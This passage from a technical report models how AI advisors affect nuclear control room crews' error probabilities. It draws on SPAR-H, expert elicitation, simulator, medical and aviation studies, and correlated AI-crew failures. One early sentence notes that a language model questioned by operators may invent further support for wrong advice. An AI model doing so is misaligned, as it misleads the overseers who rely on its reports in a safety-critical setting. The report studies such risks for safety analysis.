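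An advisor also differs from a gauge in that it supplies a conclusion rather than one piece of evidence, which can lead an operator to stop looking for more. *An Integrated Human Event Analysis System (IDHEAS)* (Xing, Parry and colleagues, 2017) describes an earlier IDHEAS method with separate decision trees for misleading or unavailable data, dismissing critical data, and ending data collection too early. Wrong advice could cause any of these. An operator might discount a correct radiation reading because the advisor has named another generator, or might never look at the reading. These trees describe automation bias better than a row for misleading gauges does, although an analyst who added the probabilities from all three could count one mistake several times.

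Questioning the advisor can also hinder the crew, because it takes time and a language model may respond to a well-founded doubt by inventing more support for its advice.

An H(wrong) of 0.5 is probably too high if the crew looks at the working gauges before it acts, and may be too low if it acts on the recommendation alone. The analogy is also incomplete when a failed gauge misled the advisor, because the crew then faces both a false reading and a false diagnosis, and the borrowed value covers only the reading.

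### Is correct advice like a good display?

Correct advice could reduce errors far more than SPAR-H's multiplier of 0.5 for a good display allows, because it supplies the answer instead of just making the evidence easier to read. It could also have no effect if the crew ignores it. In Lee and colleagues' 2008 formula, a multiplier of 0.5 means that the operator accepts half of justified corrections (r = 0.5). The people in Berger and colleagues' datasets accepted 34%, which would give a multiplier of 0.66. SPAR-H's value is therefore at least in a plausible range, although its developers did not have advice in mind.

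None of the entries for good displays covers a crew that rejects correct advice. The closest match is the decision tree for deliberately departing from a procedure. It gives a negligible probability unless the operators doubt the instruction, expect harm from following it and see a reasonable alternative. If all three conditions hold, the probability is 0.5 at a plant that enforces word-for-word compliance and 1.0 elsewhere.

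A crew told to isolate a generator could meet all three conditions, since isolation gives up a means of cooling and waiting for a clearer sign can look sensible. If this happened in 2% of ruptures with correct advice, and half of those crews failed as a result, it would add 0.01 to H(correct) and cancel the benefit in the SPAR-H column. The estimate is rough because a crew that rejects the advice may still find the right generator on its own.

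### Proposals for AI-specific factors

A method with its own entries for AI advice would avoid these analogies. Hildebrandt identifies four new performance shaping factors: the AI system's reliability, how well the operators' trust matches that reliability, the quality of communication between operators and AI, and whether the recommendation is correct.

Of the four factors, only trust and communication belong in a conditional human error probability, because they can still change how a crew behaves within a branch. The three-way split already covers reliability through the branch probabilities, and correctness determines which branch the crew is on. An analyst who also entered reliability and correctness as multipliers would count them twice.

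These factors do not yet have usable numbers. Nuclear AI Wiki describes all current human error probabilities for AI-assisted operation as illustrative and calls for simulator studies before anyone relies on them. Other researchers have tested a system that predicts operators' error probabilities in real time from their estimated workload and awareness, and uses the prediction to restrain automation. Such a system could show when a crew is struggling, but an analyst would still need to know how the same crew responds to right and wrong advice.

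### Asking experts

When no table fits, an analyst can ask people who know how crews behave, such as simulator instructors and former operators, which is an established practice in HRA. Xing and colleagues took their method's HEPs from a structured expert panel. Even IDHEAS-ECA, which rests mainly on data, includes a weight that three experts supplied in 2021. It multiplies the probability of failures of understanding and decisionmaking by 50 when work is poorly planned. The NRC requires analysts who use this weight to document its uncertainty.

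The question should describe a specific situation. For example, it could ask how many of 100 crews would fail if the advisor confidently named generator B, the level was rising in generator A, and the crews had 30 minutes to act. An abstract question such as "How strong is automation bias?" is likely to produce guesses.

Experts usually find a range easier to give than a single value, and the NRC shows how to turn a range into a distribution. Suppose an expert is 90% sure that H(wrong) lies between 0.05 and 0.8. The two ends become the 5th and 95th percentiles. If the analyst assumes a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the value follows a bell curve, its parameters are:

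σ = [ln(0.8) − ln(0.05)] / (2 × 1.645) ≈ 0.84

μ = [ln(0.8) + ln(0.05)] / 2 ≈ −1.61

The median is e^μ, or 0.20, and the mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), or about 0.29. The analyst would normally put the mean in the PRA, so a wider range raises the result even if the expert's median stays the same.

This distribution also gives an almost 3% probability that H(wrong) exceeds 1, which is impossible. The NRC's instructions cover normal, lognormal, Weibull and gamma distributions, none of which has an upper limit of 1. The missing limit hardly matters for an HEP near 0.001, but a beta distribution, which stays between 0 and 1, is a better choice for H(wrong).

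Expert elicitation is limited by what the experts have seen. Instructors have watched many crews deal with failed instruments, but few have watched a crew question a language model's advice, so they may rely on the same analogy as the tables. Their estimates could also go out of date. Stein argues that people who review safety documents change how they work if they routinely see an AI's output before forming their own judgement, and that the change is gradual and hard for them to notice. If control room crews change in the same way, H(wrong) could rise for years after the experts estimate it.

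### Bounding values

Instead of estimating H(wrong), an analyst can set it to 1, which assumes that every crew given wrong advice fails. The true value cannot be higher, whatever the effects of gauges, trust or explanations. If the advisor still lowers the total HEP under this assumption, that finding does not depend on how well crews resist wrong advice.

With SPAR-H's other values and no penalty for outages, an advisor must be correct 98 times for each error if H(wrong) is 0.5. The bounding test sets H(wrong) to 1, which only about doubles the requirement, to 198. This assumption is much too strict only if crews are good at catching the advisor's mistakes. If the true H(wrong) were 0.05, an advisor that was correct eight times for each error would be good enough, but the bounding test would reject it.

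The other inputs need more care. The analyst can set p(wrong) to the upper end of a confidence interval from tests on similar accidents, and H(unavailable) to several times the unaided crew's HEP to allow for lost skills. But the most pessimistic H(correct) is at least as high as the unaided crew's HEP, so no advisor can pass with that value. The analyst therefore needs some evidence that correct advice helps.

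A bounding value is also deliberately high, so it is not a best estimate. The fire guidelines advise against attaching an uncertainty range to their quick, conservative HEPs because these are already meant to be high. Setting H(wrong) to 1 can show that an advisor is acceptable, but leaving that value in the PRA would distort comparisons with risks estimated more realistically.

Running the calculation at both ends of the range shows whether H(wrong) needs a better estimate. With the illustrative branch probabilities and SPAR-H's other values, the total HEP is 0.00515 if wrong advice does no harm and 0.01505 if it always causes failure. The total equals the unaided crew's HEP of 0.01 when H(wrong) is 0.495. The analyst can then ask experts, or test in a simulator, the narrower question of whether more than about half of the crews that receive wrong advice fail.

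## Can experiments supply the conditional error probabilities?

A simulator experiment could replace some of the borrowed values with measured ones. Experiments in control rooms, hospitals and cockpits already provide some of the data, but none of the control-room studies covers all three advice states.

### The experiment the split needs

The experimenter would run one accident scenario, such as the tube rupture, with a fixed time limit and a fixed definition of failure. Crews that have trained with the advisor would receive correct advice, wrong advice or no advice, and their failure rates would estimate H(correct), H(wrong) and H(unavailable). Crews that have never had an advisor would face the same accident, and their failure rate would estimate H0. Crews that have lost an advisor cannot be used to estimate H0, because using the advisor may have changed how they work.

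*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) comes close to this design. In the study, 35 physicians and advanced practice providers each judged 12 written cases of medical emergencies. Three cases came without AI support, three with information that an AI had gathered, and six with information and a recommendation, which was sometimes wrong. The researchers simulated the AI so that they could control its accuracy. They needed enough wrong recommendations to measure over-reliance, but not so many that participants would stop trusting the system. A nuclear version would face the same conflict, and would also need crews that lose an AI advisor after using it for a long time.

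### Experiments in simulated plants

The NRC runs a Human Performance Test Facility, where people with little or no nuclear training carry out simplified control room tasks. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 31 novices followed a procedure for a total loss of alternating-current power and also approved changes in the plant's power level. An automated aid evaluated each step and asked the participant to approve or reject its evaluation. The aid was wrong on six of the 45 steps, or 13%. The participants knew that it was highly reliable but not perfect.

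Participants gave the right response on 94.4% of steps that required checking an instrument and 97.3% of power-change steps. These figures combine steps where the aid was right with steps where it was wrong, so they give only an upper limit on H(wrong). The average participant made 0.95 errors on the 17 checking steps, two of which had a wrong evaluation. If all the errors fell on those two steps, participants would have accepted wrong evaluations 47% of the time. The same calculation gives at most 27% for the power-change steps, where participants could spot a wrong suggestion just by comparing a number with a fixed limit. The true rates could be much lower, because some of the errors may have been rejections of correct advice.

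The published measure of "automation dependence" does not narrow the range. Watkins and colleagues define it as the share of steps on which participants followed the aid, but for checking and power-change steps their formula adds correct rejections to correct acceptances, so on those steps it measures accuracy. They also counted acceptances of wrong evaluations separately, so a reanalysis of their data could give H(wrong) directly, but not H0, because every participant had the aid.

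A chemical plant study has the opposite gap. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) tested 92 volunteers, mostly chemical engineering students, at the Politecnico di Torino on a formaldehyde plant simulator. One group had an AI system that detected faults early and recommended recovery steps. Another had the same alarms and on-screen procedures without the AI. The analysis included 21 people from each group. The table gives their failure probabilities from a Bayesian network that the researchers fitted to the results.

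| Fault | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Tank pressure control fails | 1% | 2% |
| Main nitrogen supply fails | 14% | 9% |
| Reactor cooling fails, with a flood of alarms | 64% | 69% |

None of the differences in error rate between the two groups was statistically significant. A second statistical model put the AI group slightly ahead in all three scenarios, so even the direction of the effect in the hardest scenario is uncertain. The AI clearly made people faster in the two easier scenarios, which could prevent failures in an accident with a tight time limit.

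Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, studied 47 participants in the same project. They warned that the AI could reduce situational awareness (people's grasp of what the plant is doing) and lead to over-reliance. In the preprint, eye tracking showed that people with AI support looked more at its suggestions than at the procedure. Some followed the suggestions alone, while others checked them against the procedure. The researchers treated the suggestions as optimal throughout, so the experiment could not show how either group would have performed if the AI had been wrong.

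A 2012 nuclear experiment, summarized by Abbas and colleagues, found a clearer benefit. In it, 32 graduate students had to identify the right procedure for an abnormal plant condition, and a support system cut their errors by 25%. Students in Lee and Seong's experiment made about 26% fewer diagnosis errors with a fault diagnosis system. Both results suggest that SPAR-H's multiplier of 0.5 for a good display overstates how much an advisor reduces errors, and that about 0.75 would be closer.

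*Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several degrees of automation in a simulated steam generator control task. High automation and a design that asks for the operator's consent had the best overall results. These findings help a designer choose between systems, but a PRA analyst also needs the operator's failure rate when the chosen system is wrong.

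### Is it true that no nuclear data exist?

Students had used nuclear diagnosis and procedure aids in experiments by 2007 and 2012, and the NRC's facility has tested people with an aid that makes mistakes. Nuclear AI Wiki's statement that no nuclear data on AI existed as of April 2026 is therefore wrong if taken broadly. If Bye is right that the operator's role matters more than how engineers built the technology, these results are also relevant to AI advisors.

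The statement is more accurate in a narrower sense. The NRC experiment used a scripted aid and novice participants. In *Trustworthiness and Trust*, Yamani, Jackson and colleagues (2025) reviewed 41 papers on human factors and concluded that nobody had yet studied trust in language models in the context of nuclear operations' particular risks. The team, which includes researchers at Idaho National Laboratory, was already testing how color-coding a model's confidence affects people's behavior and trust, and was extending the experiments to compare students with laboratory employees.

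*Application of Signal Detection Theory in Evaluating Trust of Information* (2025) recommends using signal detection theory to compare users' trust in a language model with the model's actual trustworthiness. Berger and colleagues also used this theory, from which they took d′ (how well people tell right advice from wrong) and c (their reluctance to take any advice). The proposed comparison would put the results into a form that an analyst could use.

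### Right and wrong advice in medicine and aviation

Medicine has the most data on wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with 40 AI suggestions, 12 of which were wrong. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers did only slightly better when the suggestion was right (82.3%), but were more than twice as likely to rate correctly when it was wrong (45.5%).

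The results for language models are mixed. In a randomized trial that Sánchez describes, physicians with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on written diagnostic cases, compared with 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians who used it got little of the possible benefit. In another trial, wrong advice from a language model misled even physicians trained in AI literacy. Stein reports a more favorable trial on chest pain, in which GPT-4 raised accuracy from 47% to 65% for one group of patients and from 63% to 80% for another.

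The effect of advice also depends on who receives it. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's suggested diagnoses helped less-experienced physicians but not specialists, and that biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Licensed operators handling an accident they have practised are probably closer to the specialists, so correct advice may help them less than it helps students.

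Stein also describes a large study of written cases in which an accurate AI raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points and a systematically biased one lowered it by 11.3. If every output of the biased AI was wrong, the break-even rule would allow roughly one wrong recommendation for every three or four correct ones, compared with one for every 98 in the tube rupture example. Clinicians make many more mistakes than the crew in that example, so advice can correct more of them. An advisor that is useful in a hospital could be far too unreliable for a control room. Having the biased AI explain its recommendations only reduced the drop in accuracy to 9.1 points below the baseline.

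In aviation, *Beyond Recommendations* (2024) tested pilots who had to choose an alternative airport. In one scenario, the AI recommended Hanover, which the airline also preferred but which was running out of capacity. One of eight pilots without AI chose Hanover without considering the traffic. With three versions of the AI, the numbers were six, four and three out of eight. Only the version with six failures is clearly worse than no AI by a one-sided exact test (p ≈ 0.02). Pooling the three versions gives 13 failures among 24 pilots, or 54%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 33% to 74%.

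Stein reports that some pilots said they would not shut down an engine in response to a false automated alert, but then did so in a simulator. Analysts who ask operators or instructors how crews would behave may therefore get estimates of H(wrong) that are too low.

### From error rates to q and r

An analyst should not copy an H(wrong) from medicine or aviation into a plant's PRA, because that figure includes mistakes people would have made without the advice. According to Stein, medical residents reading heart traces were wrong 43% of the time on their own and 52% of the time with a system that researchers had deliberately made inaccurate. Most of the errors in that 52% did not come from the advice, even though the rate is close to the illustrative H(wrong) of 0.5.

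The rates at which people reject wrong advice (q) and accept right advice (r) are easier to transfer, because they leave out most of the difference in difficulty. In the 2008 formula, a person with wrong advice succeeds with probability b_c × q, so q is the success rate with wrong advice divided by the unaided success rate. For the residents, q is 0.48 / 0.57, or 0.84, assuming all the manipulated outputs were wrong. For the pilots, it is (11/24) / (7/8), or 0.52.

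For the radiologists, the success rate with right suggestions can replace the unaided rate. The unaided rate should be no higher than this, so the substitution gives the lowest value that q could have. The last column of the table applies each q to a crew that chooses the right generator 99% of the time on its own.

| Group | Error rate with wrong advice | q | H(wrong) for the crew |
|---|---|---|---|
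| Least experienced radiologists | 80% | At least 0.25 | At most 0.75 |
| Most experienced radiologists | 55% | At least 0.55 | At most 0.45 |
| Pilots | 54% | 0.52 | 0.48 |
| Residents reading heart traces | 52% | 0.84 | 0.17 |

Lee and colleagues assumed a q of 0.3 for novices and 0.5 for skilled operators, which were reasonable guesses. The radiologists may have seen the suggestions before forming their own view, which would also affect q.

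The parameter r is the share of people's own errors that correct advice removes. It was about a quarter in the two nuclear student experiments. In the chest pain trial, GPT-4 removed 34% of the errors for one group of patients and 46% for the other. If the diagnostic trial's scores are treated as the share of correct answers, the 2008 formula gives an r between 0.08 and 0.33, depending on q. Berger and colleagues found an r of 0.34 across their datasets. All of these are below the 0.5 that SPAR-H's multiplier implies, although some of the advice in the chest pain trial was wrong, so its true r was higher than these figures.

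A lower r makes the advisor harder to justify. If r is 0.3, H(correct) in the tube rupture example is 0.007 instead of 0.005. With a q of 0.5, the total HEP is then about 0.012, which is 20% higher than without an advisor. Crews would have to reject wrong advice about 70% of the time just to match the HEP without an advisor. The residents rejected it more often than this and the pilots less often, so we cannot tell from these experiments whether the advisor would help.

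Reports of over-reliance need careful reading because researchers define it differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) defines it as the share of wrong recommendations that people switched to after first giving a different answer, which corresponds to 1 − q. *AI Knows Best* (2025) defines it as being wrong when the AI was wrong, which corresponds to H(wrong). Tutors who saw a wrong AI label were wrong 66.0% of the time, and online participants 75.5%. People with no AI made significantly fewer errors on the same questions, but still made some.

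A third measure is how often people change a right answer to a wrong one. Stein puts this at 6% to 11% of cases across clinical studies, but the rate could be much higher among cases where this mistake was possible. If the advice was wrong in a fifth of all cases and clinicians were right at first in 70% of those, they could have made the mistake in only 14% of all cases. A rate of 6% to 11% would then mean that they switched to the wrong answer in 43% to 79% of the cases where they could.

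### What happens when the tool is taken away

H(unavailable) has the least evidence. Neither the NRC experiment nor the Torino study took the aid away from people who had grown used to it. The best-known result comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Sánchez cites a study of doctors working without AI, who found adenomas in 28.4% of examinations before their clinics began using AI routinely and in 22.4% afterwards.

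The fall is large, but the study compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of it. Sánchez classes the finding as a signal that needs confirmation.

These figures are also hard to turn into an error probability, because many patients have no adenoma to find. If 40% of the patients had one, the doctors' miss rate rose from 29% to 44%, a factor of about 1.5. If only 30% had one, it rose from 5% to 25%, a factor of nearly 5. For the advisor that withholds its recommendation in 10% of ruptures, a fivefold increase would cancel the benefit, while a 1.5-fold increase would leave the total HEP at about 0.007, still below the unaided crew's 0.01.

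Operators may lose less skill than the doctors did, because they practise accidents in simulators and a plant can switch the advisor off for some of those sessions. Doctors who use AI in every examination get no such practice unless someone arranges it.

A single afternoon in a simulator cannot reveal a loss that takes months to develop, but a plant could test its crews without advice before installing the tool and every year afterwards. The plant cannot make up the first test later, because it is the only chance to measure H0 on the same crews.

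### How many crews are enough?

If no crew fails in an experiment, the HEP could still be well above zero. Suppose n crews each fail independently with probability p. The chance that none of them fails is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. With 30 crews, the upper bound is about 0.1 even if every crew succeeds, so an experiment of that size cannot show that an HEP is below 0.1.

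Showing that H(correct) is below 0.01 would take 299 crews without a failure, and showing that it is below 0.005 would take 598. Those numbers are optimistic because they assume that no crew fails. If H(correct) is 0.005, there is only a 5% chance that 598 crews will all succeed. An experimenter would then need about 2,000 trials for an 80% chance of showing that H(correct) is below 0.01. If each of the 94 US reactors had six crews, every crew would have to run the accident three or four times.

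H(wrong) is much easier to measure because it is probably large. If 5 of 30 misled crews fail, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6% to 35%, clearly below the illustrative advisor's break-even value of about one half. If 25 fail, the interval runs from about 65% to 94%, above that value. Only a result near the middle would leave it unclear whether the advisor reduces the total HEP. For example, 15 failures give an interval from 31% to 69%. With SPAR-H's other values, the total HEP would then lie between about 0.008 and 0.012, a range that includes the unaided crew's 0.01.

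These calculations count each crew once. The NRC's participants each saw 12 wrong evaluations over two runs, about 370 in total, but responses from the same person are not independent. Someone who has caught one mistake will probably look harder for the next. The first wrong recommendation a crew receives in a real accident may be the only one, so experimenters should report responses to the first wrong recommendation separately.

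An experimenter can estimate H(correct) indirectly by making the accident so hard that unaided crews fail 30% of the time, then measuring how far correct advice reduces that rate. Detecting a fall to 15% with 80% power takes about 120 crews in each group. The analyst would then apply the same proportional reduction to the HEP of an easier accident. However, the proportion may depend on the accident's difficulty. In the Torino results, the AI's apparent benefit in the nitrogen fault did not carry over to the alarm flood, but 21 people per group were too few to tell whether the proportion depends on difficulty.

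### From the laboratory to the control room

Experiments present wrong advice far more often than a plant would accept. The advice was wrong 13% of the time in the NRC experiment, 30% in the mammography study and about a third of the time in *Adjust for Trust*, compared with 1% in the tube rupture example. *Human Response to an AI-Based Decision Support System* (2022) found that people's reliance on an aid matched its accuracy. Participants who see frequent errors therefore become more suspicious than operators whose advisor is almost always right, so the experiments underestimate H(wrong). They probably also overestimate H(correct), because suspicious people reject more good advice.

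Using students probably pushes H(wrong) in the other direction. Wrong suggestions misled the least experienced radiologists much more often than the most experienced, and misled online participants more often than tutors. But trained people still made many of these errors. Students also fail more often without help, so an advisor has more mistakes to correct and looks more useful than it would be to a licensed crew.

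Professional status alone may not predict how often people follow wrong advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and people switched to an AI's wrong advice in at most 9.0% of cases in either group. That is far below the rates for radiologists and tutors, partly because the study counted only people who changed their answer. The evidence on nurses comes mostly from students. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety critical settings* describes a patient-monitoring experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. The researchers recommend testing how people respond to good, mediocre and poor AI performance, which would let an analyst see how H(wrong) changes with the advisor's accuracy.

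Most experiments test people alone, but a control room has a crew. A colleague who has not relied on the advice may catch the mistake, so individual results probably overstate H(wrong). The overstatement may be small, since Stein cites experiments in which teams were no better than individuals at noticing problems that automation had failed to flag.

The effort of checking the advice also matters. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions while labeling data and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra work. A crew that can see the water levels of all its steam generators on one screen can check a recommendation more easily than a radiologist can, which suggests a lower H(wrong). During an accident with many alarms and little time, the crew may not make even that check.

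People in an experiment also expect something to go wrong, which keeps them alert. A real tube rupture would surprise the crew, so simulator results probably understate all the HEPs, including H0.

The two largest of these effects on H(wrong) oppose each other. Licensed operators should resist wrong advice better than students do, but an advisor that is rarely wrong should make them less watchful. The mammography study gives some idea of how much experience helps. Measuring the effect of rare errors is harder, because an experimenter would have to give crews hundreds of correct recommendations before the first wrong one.

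Ordinary training could provide that history. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes giving people deliberately faulty advice during their work to see whether they reject it, and correcting any harm if they accept it. A nuclear plant could confine such drills to its training simulator, where accepting the advice harms nobody. If 500 licensed crews each received one wrong recommendation a year, one year of drills would measure H(wrong) to within about 4 or 5 percentage points. The result would apply only to plants that keep running the drills, because crews that expect an occasional false recommendation are likely to check the advisor more carefully.

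## What if the AI is most often wrong in the plant states that are hardest for the crew?

Even a carefully measured conditional HEP can be wrong for a PRA if the experiment used different plant states from those in which the advisor fails. The advisor's chance of being wrong and the crew's chance of noticing both vary from accident to accident. If the advisor tends to be wrong in plant states that already confuse the crew, multiplying an average p(wrong) by an average H(wrong) understates the risk.

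### Branch probabilities for one accident

A developer usually reports an advisor's accuracy over a mix of test accidents, in proportions the developer chose, but a branch probability has to hold for the particular accident in the event tree. Suppose a test set contains ten kinds of accident in equal numbers, and the advisor is wrong in 5.5% of the tube ruptures and 0.5% of everything else. Its average error rate is 1%, and an analyst who used that figure for the tube rupture would understate p(wrong) by a factor of 5.5.

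Researchers are starting to publish accuracy by accident type. Stefenon and Yow (2026), in *Stacked graph attention network hypertuned by Heteroscedastic and Evolutionary Bayesian Optimization*, trained a neural network on data from a reactor simulator. It was right in 98.3% of cases based on a steam generator tube rupture and 95.0% of cases based on a loss of alternating-current power, so its error rate was about three times as high for the power loss. The evidence is weak because the samples were small and accuracy for the power loss had a spread of about 13.5 percentage points. The network also had an easier task than an advisor would, since it only had to tell normal plant data from normal data with a faulty reading inserted.

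Stefenon and Yow simulated the accidents at extreme settings, up to 1,000% of normal. A small leak with one ambiguous reading is probably harder for such a network to recognize, and it is also harder for a crew.

### A model from breast screening

*Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) models what happens when a person and a machine find the same cases difficult. The machine is software that marks suspicious features on mammograms. A human reader looks at the films and the marks and decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. The model covers only patients who have cancer, so the machine fails if it marks none of the features that indicate the cancer, and the reader fails by not recalling the patient.

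Their first model followed the intended procedure, in which the reader examines the films alone and then looks at the marks. A feature escapes attention only if both miss it:

P(both miss) = P(machine misses) × P(reader misses) + covariance

The covariance measures how much the two tend to miss features on the same films. It is zero if their misses are independent, positive if the same films are hard for both, and negative if each does better on the films the other finds hard.

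Strigini and colleagues decided that the data could not support this model. Readers may not detect features and classify them in two separate steps, and they may look at the machine's marks first despite their instructions. They may also judge a feature differently because the machine marked it.

The second model makes no assumption about how the marks influence the reader. It needs only the reader's failure probability when the machine succeeds and when it fails, so it is the three-way split without the unavailable state. The difference is that Strigini and colleagues wrote it separately for each class of case. In this report's notation, p(x) is the share of cases in class x, m(x) is the probability that the machine fails in that class, and the two conditional failure probabilities also depend on x:

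P(reader fails) = Σ p(x) × [H(correct, x) × (1 − m(x)) + H(wrong, x) × m(x)]

They then defined an index of how closely the reader's success depends on the machine's:

t(x) = H(wrong, x) − H(correct, x)

If t(x) is 1, the reader is right exactly when the machine is. If it is 0, the reader fails equally often either way. A t(x) of 0 does not mean that readers do as well as they would without the machine, because a reader who ignores the marks may still find them distracting. Putting t(x) into the formula gives:

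P(reader fails) = Σ p(x) × [H(correct, x) + m(x) × t(x)]

The first term sets a minimum failure probability that improving the machine cannot reduce unless the reader also gets better at using correct marks.

Strigini and colleagues illustrated the model with invented figures of a realistic size.

| Class of case | Share in the field | Machine fails | Reader fails if machine succeeds | Reader fails if machine fails | t(x) |
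|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Difficult | 10% | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

The reader fails in 14.3% of easy cases and 60.5% of difficult ones. Weighted by how often each class occurs, the total is 0.189.

### What the averages leave out

An analyst who had only the averages would know that the machine fails in 10.4% of cases, that t averages 0.086 and that readers with correct marks fail 16.6% of the time. Strigini and colleagues showed that these three numbers are not enough, because the total has a fourth part:

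P(reader fails) = mean H(correct) + mean m × mean t + covariance of m and t

The covariance is the mean of the product m(x) × t(x) minus the product of the two means, or 0.0230 − 0.0089 = 0.0141. The total is then:

0.166 + 0.104 × 0.086 + 0.0141 = 0.189

Without the covariance it would be 0.175. The difference looks small because readers miss many cancers even when the marks are correct. But the part that depends on the machine's failures is 0.023, and calculating it from the averages alone gives 0.009, less than half of that.

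The split by advice state can still give the exact answer if the analyst averages H(wrong) over the cases where the machine fails and H(correct) over the cases where it succeeds. Difficult cases make up 10% of all cases but 39% of the machine's failures, so H(wrong) averages 0.46 over the failures and only 0.25 over all cases. H(correct) changes less, from 0.157 over the successes to 0.166 over all cases.

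| How the analyst averages | H(correct) | H(wrong) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each over the cases where it applies | 0.157 | 0.46 | 0.896 × 0.157 + 0.104 × 0.46 ≈ 0.189 |
| Both over all cases | 0.166 | 0.25 | 0.896 × 0.166 + 0.104 × 0.25 ≈ 0.175 |

Experimenters who write wrong advice into an ordinary scenario measure H(wrong) for ordinary scenarios, but the split requires H(wrong) for the scenarios in which the advisor actually gives wrong advice.

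A measured H(wrong) also changes with the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues described a hypothetical trial in which 20% of the cases were difficult, compared with 10% in the field. When the machine failed, readers would also fail in 61% of cases in the trial but 46% in the field, although the readers, the machine and the cases within each class were the same. An analyst can correct for this only if the experimenters report results by class.

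The model also implies that improving the AI helps most in difficult cases. Cutting its failure rate tenfold on easy cases removes failures from 5.7% of all cases but lowers the total only from 0.189 to 0.187. The same cut on difficult cases removes failures from only 3.7% of all cases but lowers the total from 0.189 to 0.171, about eight times the reduction. A developer aiming for the highest average accuracy would choose to improve the easy cases, because that removes more AI failures, even though it lowers the total less.

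### The same calculation for a tube rupture

Readers of mammograms fail often, so the covariance adds less than a tenth to their total failure probability. It matters more for control room crews, who rarely fail without wrong advice. Suppose 95% of tube ruptures are typical, with working instruments and familiar symptoms, and 5% are atypical, with a failed monitor or a second fault. The values below are illustrative. The averages for the unaided crew and for H(correct) match the earlier tube rupture example, and this example omits outages.

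| | Typical | Atypical | All ruptures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability that the AI is wrong | 0.002 | 0.10 | 0.0069 |
| H(wrong) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.135 |
| H(correct) | 0.004 | 0.024 | 0.005 |
| HEP of the crew without an advisor | 0.008 | 0.048 | 0.010 |
| HEP of the crew with the advisor | 0.0042 | 0.102 | 0.0091 |

Wrong advice contributes 0.95 × 0.002 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.8, or about 0.0042, to the total HEP. Multiplying the averages gives 0.0069 × 0.135, or about 0.0009, which is too low by a factor of 4.5. Atypical ruptures account for 95% of the true contribution.

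Using the averages also overstates the advisor's benefit. It gives a total HEP of about 0.0059, 41% lower than the unaided crew's, but the true total is 0.0091, which is 9% lower. The advisor roughly halves the HEP in typical ruptures but more than doubles it in atypical ones.

An ordinary accuracy test could easily miss this problem. In 1,000 test ruptures with the same mix, the advisor would make about two errors in the 950 typical cases and five in the 50 atypical ones. The total of about seven errors would look like a good result unless someone sorted them by plant state.

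Operators would also have trouble noticing this pattern. Strigini and colleagues point out that readers may see too few of the machine's missed cancers to notice a change in their rate. A crew would meet atypical ruptures mainly in the simulator, if at all, so its trust in the advisor would come mostly from cases where the advice is wrong 2 times in 1,000. The crew might then trust the advisor just as much in cases where it is wrong one time in ten.

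### Sensors that mislead the AI and the crew

Faulty instruments are the most direct reason to expect the AI and the crew to fail together. Cho and Lee list sensitivity to instrument faults as a barrier to using AI diagnosis in plants, and misjudging faulty readings as an error that operators make. If the AI and the crew rely on the same pressure sensor, one fault can mislead both.

In 2008, Lee and colleagues modelled a tube rupture that included this kind of fault, a common-cause failure of the reactor's pressure sensors. The modelled operator also used pressure as one of the indicators, yet they gave the diagnosis system a fixed reliability and treated its errors as independent of the operator's.

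Joint probabilities correct this part of the formula. Let j be the probability that the operator's first assessment and the diagnosis system are both wrong in the same accident. Adding up the failing paths gives:

P(wrong assessment) = (1 − q) × f_w + (1 − r) × b_w + (q + r − 1) × j

As before, f_w and b_w are the error rates of the system and the operator, q is the chance of keeping a right assessment against wrong advice, and r is the chance of accepting a justified correction. For the skilled operators of 2008, q and r are both 0.5, so the last term disappears and the overlap makes no difference. For the novices, q and r are both 0.3, and more overlap lowers the failure probability. They resolve disagreements correctly less often than chance, so they do better with fewer of them.

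Overlap between the system's errors and the operator's does harm when operators can tell right advice from wrong. With the rates from Berger and colleagues' datasets (q = 0.80 and r = 0.34), b_w = 0.0075 and a 99% reliable system, the chance of a wrong assessment would be 0.0070 if the errors were independent. If the system were wrong every time the operator was, the chance would be 0.0080, which is worse than having no system, because the system could never correct a mistake but could still cause one.

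Even this version understates the harm, because it keeps q fixed. An operator rejects wrong advice by finding a reading that contradicts it. If the sensor behind that reading has failed, q falls when the operator most needs to catch the error.

Failed sensors are also much more common in some accident sequences than in others. In the first event tree, the automatic systems fail in one rupture in 1,000. Suppose failed sensors cause half of those failures, and the advisor is wrong 40% of the time with failed sensors and 1% of the time otherwise. Then p(wrong) is about 1% over all ruptures, but about 20% in those where the automatic systems have failed and the crew has to start the equipment by hand. A branch probability must therefore depend on the branches before it as well as the initiating event.

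### One simulator for the AI and the crew

Real accidents are too rare to train an AI on, so developers use simulators. Stefenon and Yow used PCTRAN, a desktop simulator also used to train people. *Research on a Small Modular Reactor Fault Diagnosis System* (2025) used a version of PCTRAN for a small Korean reactor design, and describes operator training as another use of the simulator. Licensed crews normally practise on a simulator of their own plant, but the developer of an AI advisor would also prefer that simulator, because its data should match the plant best.

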